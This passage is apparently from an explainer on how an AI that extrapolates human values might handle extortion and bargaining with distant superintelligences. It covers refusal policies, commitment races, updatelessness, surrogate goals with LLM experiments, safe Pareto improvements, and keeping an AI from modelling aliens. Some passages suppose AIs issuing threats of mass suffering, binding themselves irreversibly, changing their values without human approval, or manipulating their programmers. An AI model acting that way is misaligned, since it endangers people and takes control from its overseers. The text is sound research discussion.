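| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| $1,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | $1,000,000 |
| $1,000,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | $1,000,000,000 |

In the last row, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one refuser in a billion suffers the harm. An AI probably could not be that sure about agents it has never observed. The case for refusing is therefore weakest against the worst threats, such as one a distant superintelligence might make to create an enormous number of suffering people unless it receives a few galaxies.

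A rule of paying whenever the harm is large enough would make things worse. If threateners knew that the AI paid $1,000 to avoid any harm above $1,000,000, they would threaten harms slightly above that amount. The AI does better to choose one policy for threats of every size, and to ask which threats would remain if it refused them all. Whether refusing is cheaper than paying depends on how quickly *r* falls as the harm grows. Suppose *r* is 5% for a harm of $10,000. If it falls by a factor of ten whenever the harm grows tenfold, refusing always costs $500 on average. If it falls only by a factor of five, refusing costs an average of $1,000 when the harm is $100,000 and $2,000 when it is $1,000,000, so paying is cheaper for large threats.

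Carrying out a larger threat usually takes more resources, which should make threateners choose their targets more carefully. But a superintelligence could perhaps simulate great suffering with very few resources, and nobody has a good estimate of *r* for threats of any size.

### Who would still threaten a refuser

Some threateners can't tell who will refuse. In the forum discussion *Blackmail, continued*, one participant imagines 10 updateless agents among 1,000 causal ones. If Alice threatened all of them, she would collect $1,000,000 from those who paid and spend $5,000 punishing those who refused. So she would threaten everyone, and *r* would be 100%. A distant superintelligence that knew only roughly what kinds of AI exist would be in a similar position.

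Refusers could try to make themselves recognizable, or protect one another by contributing to a common defence fund. But another participant argues that if payers notice that refusers go unharmed, they may expect to be let off too. Alice would then have a reason to punish even the refusers she has identified, unless she can convince the payers that she can tell them apart from refusers.

Other threateners may have bound themselves to punish refusal whatever the target's policy. Ellsberg (1968) points out in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat hard to believe. A refusal is also hard to believe, because if Alice is sure to press the button when Bob refuses, refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying. Alice would benefit if Bob believed that nothing could change her mind, and Bob would benefit if Alice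 believed the same of him.

The no-threat argument assumes that Bob settles his policy and Alice responds to it. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers this assumption unjustified. Bob refuses to let his policy depend on Alice's because he doesn't want her to exploit him. Alice might use similar logic and make a demand that doesn't depend on Bob's response, reasoning that many targets give in to such demands. Being updateless doesn't prevent this, since two updateless agents could each ignore what they know about the other's demands. If they started with different beliefs about how the other would act, each could expect to do better by standing firm. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but doesn't think this argument shows that they will.

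Replies to *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* show both the appeal and the danger of refusing extortion. The game adds an option that destroys both players to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. One reply describes a "Naive Extorter", which carries out its threat even against a rock, and a "Prudent Extorter", which extorts only those who give in. The prudent one cooperates with anyone who can't be extorted but will cooperate in return. Prudent Extorters do well with each other and waste no threats on rocks. When one meets a Naive Extorter, both die. The no-threat argument works against prudent extorters, but it is unclear how many extorters are naive. Naive ones would do badly in a universe full of refusers, though with Alice's payoffs, threatening everyone is profitable if more than a third of targets give in.

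A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* thinks some considerations favor the targets, such as the chance that they will cooperate with one another, and others favor the threateners. Another commenter asks whether anyone has formalized a logical decision theory that produces these results, and a third recalls Yudkowsky calling that an open problem.

Refusal does not deter agents that want the harm for its own sake, like the 1% who would create hell. If such an agent would cause $10,000 of harm but stop for $1,000, a refuser loses $9,000 more than someone who pays.

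### Recognizing a threat

An AI could avoid that loss by refusing threats and meeting the demands of agents that would do the harm anyway, but it would have to tell the two apart. Comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* give the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would rather have the house than no payments, so it isn't bluffing or punishing anyone, and an owner who treated this as a threat and ignored it would lose the house.

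A commenter raises the harder case of a driver who sees a boulder rolling toward the car. The driver should swerve, because the boulder's path doesn't depend on what drivers do. Agents therefore have an incentive to look like boulders. The original poster replies that a logical agent swerves for natural boulders but not for those set rolling to influence drivers, including an agent that turned itself into a boulder. This policy is coherent, but to follow it the driver must know where the boulder came from. Another commenter points out that an agent could also send a representative with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with customer service staff.

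Suppose an AI with a policy of paying would face 100 agents, each demanding $1,000 and threatening $10,000 of harm. Five would do the harm if unpaid, whatever the AI's policy, and the other 95 make threats only because they expect payment. Paying everyone costs $100,000. Refusing everyone costs $50,000, because the five do their harm but the 95 never make their threats. Paying only the five costs $5,000, if the AI can identify them and no one else can pass for them.

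The AI would have to identify the five from theory alone when dealing with distant agents. A superintelligence that loves suffering might have come about by accident, or another agent might have built it in the hope that others would make concessions to get it to stop. The two could behave identically and differ only in their history. If the AI became known for making concessions to the first kind, other agents would have a reason to build more of the second.

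### Paying some of the time

An agent can give in to threats some of the time without making them profitable. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes Yudkowsky's strategy for a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves them both with nothing. If the proposer tries to keep $9, the other player accepts with a probability just under 5/9, or about 55%. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 from a fair split, so has no incentive to demand more, and the other player still gets $1 more than half of the time.

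The same idea applies to extortion. Alice profits from threatening Bob only if he pays more than a third of the time. If he pays 33% of the time, she loses $5 on average, so she has no reason to threaten him. If she threatens him by mistake, he loses an average of $7,030 instead of $10,000. This partial refusal beats always paying when *r* is below about 14%, compared with 10% for always refusing.

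The strategy protects Bob more if the threat is expensive to carry out. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, he could pay 83% of the time without making threats profitable, and a mistaken threat would cost him about $2,530 on average. If it cost her $5, he could pay less than 0.5% of the time, and the strategy would hardly differ from refusing outright. The strategy also requires Bob to know Alice's payoffs. The post's advice for a target that knows nothing about them is not to give in, and an AI facing a distant superintelligence might often be in that position.

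### After the threat has arrived

Refusing may seem senseless once a threat has been made, even if it is the best policy. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who would be ruined if an indiscretion became public. They can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. The victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but this victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

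A later critic makes the odds more extreme, with only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that the blackmailer picks someone who would refuse. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn defends refusal by its expected value. An agent with that policy will almost certainly never face the choice, whereas one with a policy of paying is a target. Heighn argues that we should judge the policy, which can be good even if it occasionally turns out badly.

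Another reply, quoted in the comments on Schwarz's post, is that the victim may not be real. The blackmailer predicts what the victim will do by imagining the scene, so the person deciding might be the imagined one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical. That is a reasonable answer for a human, but an AI that another agent might be simulating in detail can't be so sure. If it is the simulation, its refusal might prevent the threat, which even a causal reasoner could accept as a reason to refuse.

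The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz compares agents who face the same choice, and among those who have received the threat, those who pay do better. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the threats that refusers never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should consider this, but denies that refusers or one-boxers must do better. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a predictor who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for agents who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

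Yudkowsky and Soares would call this problem unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in some other problem. Schwarz thinks the original problem is no fairer. For someone designing an AI, fairness matters less than which agents the AI is likely to meet. Extorters gain by looking for targets who give in, but it is unclear what anyone would gain by rewarding agents for that disposition. A commenter similarly argues that people often judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, while predictors like Schwarz's vengeful one are much rarer.

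*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a position between the two. It observes that everyone agrees people should bind themselves to refuse if they can do so before a good predictor chooses her victims. It suggests making a single general commitment, in advance, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound oneself to do. Refusing a blackmailer may then be irrational in the moment, but it keeps to an earlier decision. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, but he would say that a bound agent is carrying out a plan and no longer deciding anything.

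Such a commitment could demand a great deal. The post illustrates this with a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left two boxes. One holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The other holds a real bomb if she predicted that the agent would choose the glitter on seeing the real bomb, and is empty otherwise. The agent sees the real bomb. A functional agent takes that box and burns to death, because the predictor almost always leaves the box empty for an agent with this policy, which spares it the cleaning. By the same reasoning, an AI might have to refuse a distant agent's demand even if it had established beyond doubt that the agent would carry out a threat to torture a billion people.

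Schwarz would instead make the agent refuse by changing what it wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather suffer than submit, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. In Baumann's example, Bob's pride would have to be worth more than $9,000 to him. If the threatened harm were $1 billion, his pride would have to be worth almost $1 billion. Pride could protect an AI from moderate threats, but it could prevent submission to the worst ones only if the AI cared more about not submitting than about an immense amount of suffering. The people whose values the AI extrapolates might not have that preference, and if they don't, an AI that is supposed to serve their values shouldn't adopt it.

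### Who would decide to refuse

An AI that is still working out human values can't calculate *d*/*D*, because those values determine how bad each loss is. Suppose a distant superintelligence demands 1% of the AI's galaxies and threatens to make a great many people suffer. If the extrapolated people would consider the suffering 10 times as bad as losing the galaxies, they should refuse when *r* is below 10%. If they would consider it 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. So if *r* is 1%, they should refuse in the first case and give up the galaxies in the second. An AI that refused before it knew which case applied would be guessing what its goal is.

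The designers could nevertheless make refusal a permanent rule. If threateners could predict the AI well, this would protect people with either set of values, and those who would have given in might be grateful that nobody had threatened them. But if many threateners made threats anyway, the AI would let people suffer even when the humans it served would have given up the galaxies to save them. It might also refuse to bargain with agents that wanted the suffering for its own sake, if it mistook them for extorters.

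Leaving the decision to the extrapolated people would respect their wishes, but they might not refuse extortion. CEV consults people after they have learned as much as possible, including which threats are real, whereas an updateless policy keeps to what looked best beforehand. If the extrapolated people came to agree with Schwarz, they would give in once they were convinced that a threat was real, and a superintelligence that foresaw this would have a reason to threaten them. But they might refuse even without a special decision theory. Schwarz notes that real people care about their integrity and about punishing unfair offers, and the extrapolated people might still care about these things.

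A threatener would care only about what the AI does with its resources. An AI that refused every threat itself would still hand over the galaxies if the extrapolated people had given in. If the AI gave in before the extrapolation was finished, the galaxies would be lost even if those people would have refused. Even a small chance that the AI or the people would give in could be enough to attract threats. For example, if punishing Bob costs Alice only $5, she expects to profit from demanding $1,000 as long as there is more than a 0.5% chance that he will pay.

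The designers might therefore ask the extrapolated people to choose a policy before they study any particular threatener, and have the AI keep to it even if those people later want to change it. The policy would at least be their own, but the designers would have to decide how early to ask for it. People much like those alive today would know too little to estimate *r* or to tell a threat from an offer. After a million years of reflection they might know enough, but by then they could also have modelled a threatener well enough for it to influence their choice.

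## Racing to commit first, and agreements that limit the damage

The best time to commit to a policy also depends on what other agents are doing. An agent that commits first can force the rest to adapt, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought things through. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race. Kokotajlo isn't certain that it is a big problem, but he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than giving an AI the right values.

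### A race over 100 units

Suppose two agents must divide 100 units, and each can either bind itself to demand 60 or wait. If only one binds itself, the other finds out and takes the remaining 40. If both wait, they split the units equally. If both bind themselves, their demands add up to 120 and neither gets anything.

| | The other waits | The other binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits | 50 | 40 |
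| The agent binds itself | 60 | 0 |

If the other agent binds itself with probability *p*, binding is worth 60(1 − *p*) on average and waiting is worth 50 − 10*p*. Binding is therefore better when *p* is below 20%. If two agents each think the other is less than 20% likely to bind itself, both will bind themselves and get nothing.

Greedier demands make the race worse, because an agent that waits will accept even 10 units rather than nothing. The table shows what happens if each agent binds itself just often enough that the other gains as much from binding as from waiting.

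| Demand | How often each agent binds itself | Chance that both do | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Both agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while the other is still learning. Kokotajlo argues that agents who consider only the consequences of their acts are bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who luckily couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

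Even agents that want only to protect themselves can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they divide 100 units, the first AI values every unit equally, and the second values its share as the square root of the units it gets. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second 38.2. These demands total 104.9 units, so each AI would see the other as a bully, and they could go to war over about 5 units.

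An obvious remedy is an escape clause, under which each agent demands 60 unless it discovers that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But other agents could exploit the clause by demanding more, as the Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group that studies conflict between AIs, points out in its agenda on preventing such conflicts. Each agent may therefore prefer to leave it out. Another proposal is to delay when commitments become binding, so that each party could withdraw after seeing what the others had done. This might work for AIs on the same planet, but agents that can't communicate have no way to announce a commitment or agree on when the delay ends.

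Kokotajlo also considers the objection that people rarely ruin themselves in this way. He replies that an AI could alter its own code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and that it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. People do sometimes fight ruinous wars, especially when no authority can restrain them.

### Earlier in logical time

Distant agents can race to commit first even though no signal can tell one of them what another has done. Their order in the race depends on who takes account of whom, and decision theorists call this order logical time. Agent A is earlier than agent B in logical time if B considers A's commitment when deciding but A doesn't consider B's. An AI built this century could be later in logical time than one built a billion years from now, if it works out what that AI will demand before settling its own demand.

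An agent can gain an advantage by thinking less. A simple program that always demands 60 units is easy to predict and doesn't predict anyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can make a commitment that the better predictor is sure to notice. A superintelligence might therefore regret predicting a much simpler agent. At any step of its reasoning, it might discover that the other agent has already claimed 60 units, so it has a reason to stop reasoning and commit first.

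*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could escape the pressure to commit first by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. This protects it from manipulation, but if both agents do it, neither knows what the other has demanded. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now defends a narrower claim: if the two demands overlap only slightly, the proposed solution can prevent a disaster.

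### Choosing what to ignore

An updateless agent may seem to have no need to race, since it need not give in when it learns that another agent has already committed itself. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning something would harm it only if another agent punished it for learning it, and that agent would have to sacrifice some of its own interests out of spite.

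Soto thinks this still leaves the agent with the hardest decision, which is what knowledge its policy may depend on. He adapts the earlier case in which a predictor tosses a coin and may ask for $100, replacing the coin with a mathematical fact such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that doesn't know the answer still does better on average with a policy of paying. If it works out the digit and bases its decision on the answer, it loses that benefit. But an agent that refused to use any mathematics it had learned would be helpless in most other situations. An agent also can't learn everything and then select which facts to use, because the selection would depend on those facts.

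Ignoring more information makes an agent harder to coerce but more dependent on its first guesses. Suppose an AI initially believes that other agents bind themselves 10% of the time, and it adopts a policy of demanding 60 units whatever it learns. If the true figure is 50%, the AI gets 30 units on average, but it could have had 45 by waiting. Soto thinks no simple rule could tell agents how much information to ignore, and that agents with different histories may choose differently. He sees a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences would settle on the same clear degree of updatelessness and then coordinate easily.

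Some researchers hope to soften the choice with "open-minded" updatelessness, which lets an agent revise its starting beliefs when it discovers a possibility it had not considered. DiGiovanni agrees that this would help an agent whose demands conflict with others' only because it overlooked a fairer solution. But it would not help two agents that know about every solution and still deliberately disregard each other's demands.

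Yudkowsky is right that information doesn't have to harm an agent that uses it as a well-informed earlier self would have wanted, but his reply doesn't show that two agents' earlier selves would have wanted compatible things. A commenter on Soto's argument suggests that agents could make themselves unpredictable, for example by basing decisions on a quantum random number. That would stop others from exploiting them, but it would also remove the benefit of committing, since another agent won't settle for 40 because of a demand it can't foresee.

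Competition might eventually eliminate the most stubborn agents. Soto compares a strongly updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on bets with a high average return and soon goes broke. Agents that always adapt would avoid this, but bullies might take most of their resources.

### How much to demand

DiGiovanni argues that behaving like a logical decision theorist doesn't determine how much an agent should ask for. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can see that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and each can bind itself to cooperate if the other makes the same commitment. But when they divide 100 units, splits of 60-40 and 40-60 both waste nothing, and the agents prefer different ones, so a promise to cooperate doesn't settle which split they choose.

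One popular answer is to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers often enough to make them unprofitable, as Yudkowsky recommends for splitting $10. This deters agents that adjust their demands to the policy, but not an agent that committed earlier because it expected a weaker opponent. The fair agent also cannot assume that its own restraint will lead other agents to show restraint. It might have learned during training that others treat it better when they see it keep commitments, but that is no evidence that an agent which has never observed it will also demand only a fair share.

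A critic replied that an agent might know, from experience or from simulating others, that most will accept only a roughly equal division. DiGiovanni thinks this matters and expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, because more agents find a symmetrical split acceptable, but he doubts that superintelligences are certain to avoid them. The reply is stronger for agents that have dealt with one another before than for an AI that must guess the customs of civilizations it will never observe. An equal split is an obvious choice when both sides value the same units in the same way, but the two AIs that disagreed about bullying had no such obvious choice.

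### Committing for values that nobody has computed

An AI that is still extrapolating human values has a further reason to hesitate before binding itself. If it thinks there is a 15% chance that the other agent has bound itself to demand 60, whether the AI should bind itself depends on what the extrapolated people turn out to want.

| What the people turn out to value | Binding to 60 | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
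| Every unit equally | 51 | 48.5 |
| The square root of the units | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Every unit equally, but a collision is as bad as 100 units are good | 36 | 48.5 |

An early commitment would be right only in the first case, and the AI would have made it before knowing which case applied. Kokotajlo worries about an AI that shares human values but gets into fights with other value systems across many universes. Its opponents would have a reason to threaten people, who might then wish they had built a paperclip maximizer, since its opponents would presumably threaten to destroy paperclips instead.

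Waiting could also leave the AI with less. If other agents have bound themselves to demand 90 by the time the AI finishes the extrapolation, it must choose between accepting 10 units and entering a conflict with their commitments. Still, an AI that waits and then concedes loses only what the others demand, while one whose commitments conflict with theirs may also set off every punishment they have bound themselves to carry out.

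The designers could fix a procedure early instead of a demand. For instance, they could have the AI bargain in the way the extrapolated people would have chosen before learning what anyone else had demanded. That choice is settled even before the AI works it out, so a distant agent with a good enough model of the people could already respond to it. An agent with a poorer model would see only an undecided AI, and might try to commit first. The designers would also have to decide exactly what the people may know when they choose, which is Soto's problem again.

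It may be safer to commit to limiting the damage if demands conflict, without setting what anyone demands. Most work on this idea concerns surrogate goals and a broader class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements.

### Redirecting a threat to something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first account and coined the term a year later. In Baumann's example, an agent comes to regard the creation of a particular platinum sphere as terrible. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere, and if the agent refuses to give in, carrying out the threat only produces the sphere.

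*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical version. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI negotiate for him, and he tells it to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work and would cost her the same to carry out, but it would not harm Bob if she did.

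The earlier example, in which Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, shows how much he could save. Suppose she demands $1,000, Bob's AI pays 40% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat if it refuses. Bob could have his AI respond to a threat to burn $500 exactly as it would to a threat to press the button.

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
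|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | $100 | $100 |
| Bob's average loss | $6,400 | $400 |

Bob still loses the money his AI hands over. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) acknowledges that the method addresses only the harm from threats that someone carries out, and that paying may still make the threatener richer and more powerful. But Bob can use the method without knowing whether Alice would really press the button or how often his AI ought to pay. Alice also has no reason to oppose the surrogate goal, since it takes nothing from her, whereas a policy of refusing her would take away her chance of payment.

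### What a surrogate goal requires

Alice must believe that the AI will respond to the new threat as it would have to the old one, and she must find the new threat at least as attractive. If both threats cost her the same, she has no reason to switch, so Bob might let her threaten to burn $490 instead of $500, which raises her average gain to $106. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a response policy "concession-equivalent" if the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real threat that costs slightly more to carry out.

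If the surrogate threat is much cheaper to carry out than the original, it encourages extortion. Suppose Bob's AI pays only 30% of the time. Alice then loses $50 on average by threatening to press the button, so she leaves Bob alone. If she could instead threaten to burn $400, she would gain $20 on average, so she would threaten him.

Setting the right cost is difficult when Alice knows something Bob doesn't. Baumann raises this problem in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) begins to model it. For example, pressing the button might cost Alice an extra $300 by damaging her reputation. If Bob's AI pays 40% of the time, she loses $80 on average by threatening to press it. Bob doesn't know about the extra $300, so he offers her a surrogate that costs her $500 to carry out, and she now gains $100 on average by threatening him. An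 AI facing a distant superintelligence would have to estimate such costs from theory. The surrogate might be a meaningless computation that the superintelligence would run, using as many resources as simulating people in pain.

The new goal must also not change the rest of the agent's behavior. For example, Bob doesn't want his AI to campaign against an art exhibition in which someone burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with AI agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often the models gave in to each. They also added pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, and 1,216 situations in which nobody had made a threat but a model could stop money from burning.

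Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples made its responses to surrogate and ordinary threats much more alike, and so did a three-step procedure. In separate prompts, the model checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version. The last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, which matters because a model that knew nobody would really suffer might be less willing to give in. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's response unchanged whenever the model finds no surrogate threat in the first step.

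The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in to threats while others gave in to pointless ones. The results therefore show that separating the steps can work, but not how reliably a superintelligence would behave when facing threats its designers hadn't imagined.

### Agreements that suit everyone

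A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how agents bargain so that each ends up at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would originally have used. In symbols, let *s* be the list of the agents' original strategies and *uᵢ*(*s*) the result for agent *i*. A change *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

*uᵢ*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*s*)

for every agent *i* and every *s* in the set of strategies they might have used. The agents don't need to predict *s* or agree on what would have been fair.

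*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which is worth 8 to the first driver and 0 to her. She would never concede, because swerving is always better for her. Before the game, the drivers make a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement determines what they do and who pays whom.

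| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3 out of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 probability that they crash and otherwise both swerve. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change either driver's preferences among risky choices, so each should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. Neither driver does worse in any row, and they never have to settle who would have backed down.

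The race over 100 units has no such solution if the two agents are on their own. Three of its four outcomes already use all 100 units, so one agent could gain in them only if the other lost. The payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 must stay as they are, and any rescaling that preserves them also preserves the 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by adding an outsider. The agents could agree that if both demand 60, they will give all 100 units to the outsider instead of destroying them. Each agent still gets nothing when both demand 60, so the agreement gives neither a new reason to do so. An outsider who expects each agent to bind itself 20% of the time would pay up to 4 units in advance for this promise. If the agents split the full 4 units equally, each one's average rises from 48 to 50.

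Agents in separate universes would have trouble finding a common outsider, and could pay each other only by serving each other's goals. But payments made these agreements much more common and much more valuable when Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested them in random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to choose among the available agreements.

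Agents can also agree to renegotiate if their demands turn out to be incompatible. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one agent demands 50% of the influence over a new AI's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device unless it gets this. Under renegotiation both keep these demands, but if neither backs down, they struggle for control without the device. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study when each agent would choose such an arrangement for itself. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, nobody ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. If both demanded all 100 units and incompatible demands would otherwise leave each at −100, neither would fall below 0.

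That result relies on each agent being able to verify how the other would have behaved if it had refused to take part. It also assumes that agents commit independently, without reacting to each other's announcements. The researchers think their main argument may hold without this second assumption, but they have not finished checking.

### When safer conflicts encourage greed

Vojtěch Kovařík, who has examined these proposals in detail, thinks their main weakness is that people and AIs will behave differently once they know that conflict is less harmful. In the race over 100 units, suppose the agents agree that if both demand 60, each will get 30 instead of nothing. If they still bound themselves 20% of the time, each would average 49.2 instead of 48. But binding is now the better choice whenever the other agent binds itself less than half the time. If both start binding themselves half the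 time, they collide 25% of the time and average 45, which is less than the 48 they averaged without the agreement.

In Kovařík's example, a caravan owner promises that his guards will respond to bandits with toy weapons exactly as they would to bandits with real ones. This should spare lives, and at first the bandits gladly use toys. The owner then notices that resisting carries little risk. The caravan's payoff from resisting is 9 against toy weapons and −2 against real ones, while its payoff from giving in is 4 against toys and 3 against real weapons. Resisting is therefore better once more than half the bandits use toys. If the owner tells his guards to resist everyone, he technically keeps his promise to treat both kinds of weapon alike, but the bandits have a reason to return to real weapons. This could happen without anyone planning it, if owners come to favor guards who happen to be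 more aggressive.

Oesterheld replied that proponents already knew about this requirement and that people can sometimes meet it. For example, two parties could have lawyers negotiate for them and pay each lawyer according to the result of the mock conflict. The lawyers would then bargain as hard as the mock stakes justified, even if they knew their clients didn't care about those stakes. Kovařík suspects people would still choose more aggressive lawyers.

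Another participant argued that the caravan's owner should make a stronger promise, and that bandits should accept nothing less. The owner would choose how often his guards resist as though toy weapons didn't exist, and then apply that rate to toys. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem, but couldn't see how human institutions would make such a promise, since a world without toy weapons might have had a very different history. He found it more realistic for a single, dominant superintelligence. The other participant had been thinking of a similar case from the start, in which an AI that serves human values has to deal with distant civilizations.

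The Center on Long-Term Risk now separates two versions of the requirement. An agent satisfies "participation independence" if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side refused to take part. It satisfies "foreknowledge independence" if it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would refuse. Suppose an agent demands 60 whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 had it known in advance of a refusal. It satisfies the first version but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether an agent must satisfy both.

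If an agent needs both a surrogate goal and other bargaining commitments, it should probably adopt the surrogate goal first. It will then bargain as if it had something to lose. An agent that settles its demands first may bargain recklessly, because it knows that a harmless threat will later replace the real one. In its agenda, the group therefore warns that developers could rule out these agreements by accident. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval might stop it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when nobody was left to ask. The group expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident that earlier commitments will leave them free to do so. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for testing whether current models endorse commitments that would get in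 the way.

### Adding a surrogate goal to extrapolated values

An AI that implements CEV is supposed to pursue what the extrapolated people want, and they presumably don't object to a meaningless computation in another universe. If the AI made preventing such computations a goal in itself, it might use the resources of whole galaxies to do so. Baumann's sphere would create the same problem wherever such spheres might form by accident.

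The designers could avoid most of this by changing only how the AI responds to threats, since a concession-equivalent policy doesn't require a new preference. Suppose a distant superintelligence demands 1% of the AI's galaxies and threatens to run the meaningless computation. The AI would translate this into the threat it replaces, perhaps to make a billion people suffer, and respond as the people's extrapolated values required. The designers could specify the translation before the extrapolation was finished, because it only matches each harmless event to the harm it stands for. The people's values would still determine how bad the harm is and whether to give up the galaxies to prevent it.

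This keeps their values intact but may not produce the decision they would want at the time. Once they knew that the superintelligence would only waste some computing power, they would probably prefer to keep the galaxies. If the AI followed that preference, it would be like the caravan owner who told his guards to resist everyone, and the superintelligence would have a reason to threaten real people instead. The AI could hide the substitution from the extrapolated people, much as Oesterheld and colleagues hid it from their models, but CEV requires that people know what the AI knows. They would have to endorse the policy in advance to avoid threats of real suffering, understanding that they might one day give up galaxies to prevent something harmless.

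Even with their approval, a surrogate goal would protect only against agents that cause harm in order to influence the AI. An agent that wants suffering for its own sake gains nothing by running a meaningless computation instead. The surrogate would also have to cover threats against the extrapolated people during their deliberation, because the AI would carry out whatever they conceded.

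## Keeping the AI from reasoning about distant minds, or delegating the problem

Policies of refusal, early commitments and surrogate goals are meant to control how the AI responds to distant superintelligences, but they still let it think about them. Its designers could instead keep it from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Or they could leave the problem to the AI and the people whose values it extrapolates, who should eventually understand the problem better than any designer does now.

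### An AI that doesn't think about aliens

Yudkowsky proposes on Arbital that the first advanced AI should be one that "just does not think about aliens, period". This would be an epistemic exclusion, which *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines as a limit that keeps an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality. A milder version would allow only a restricted kind of model, even if a better one would predict more accurately. For example, an AI might have only a crude model of human minds, so that it could not manipulate its programmers.

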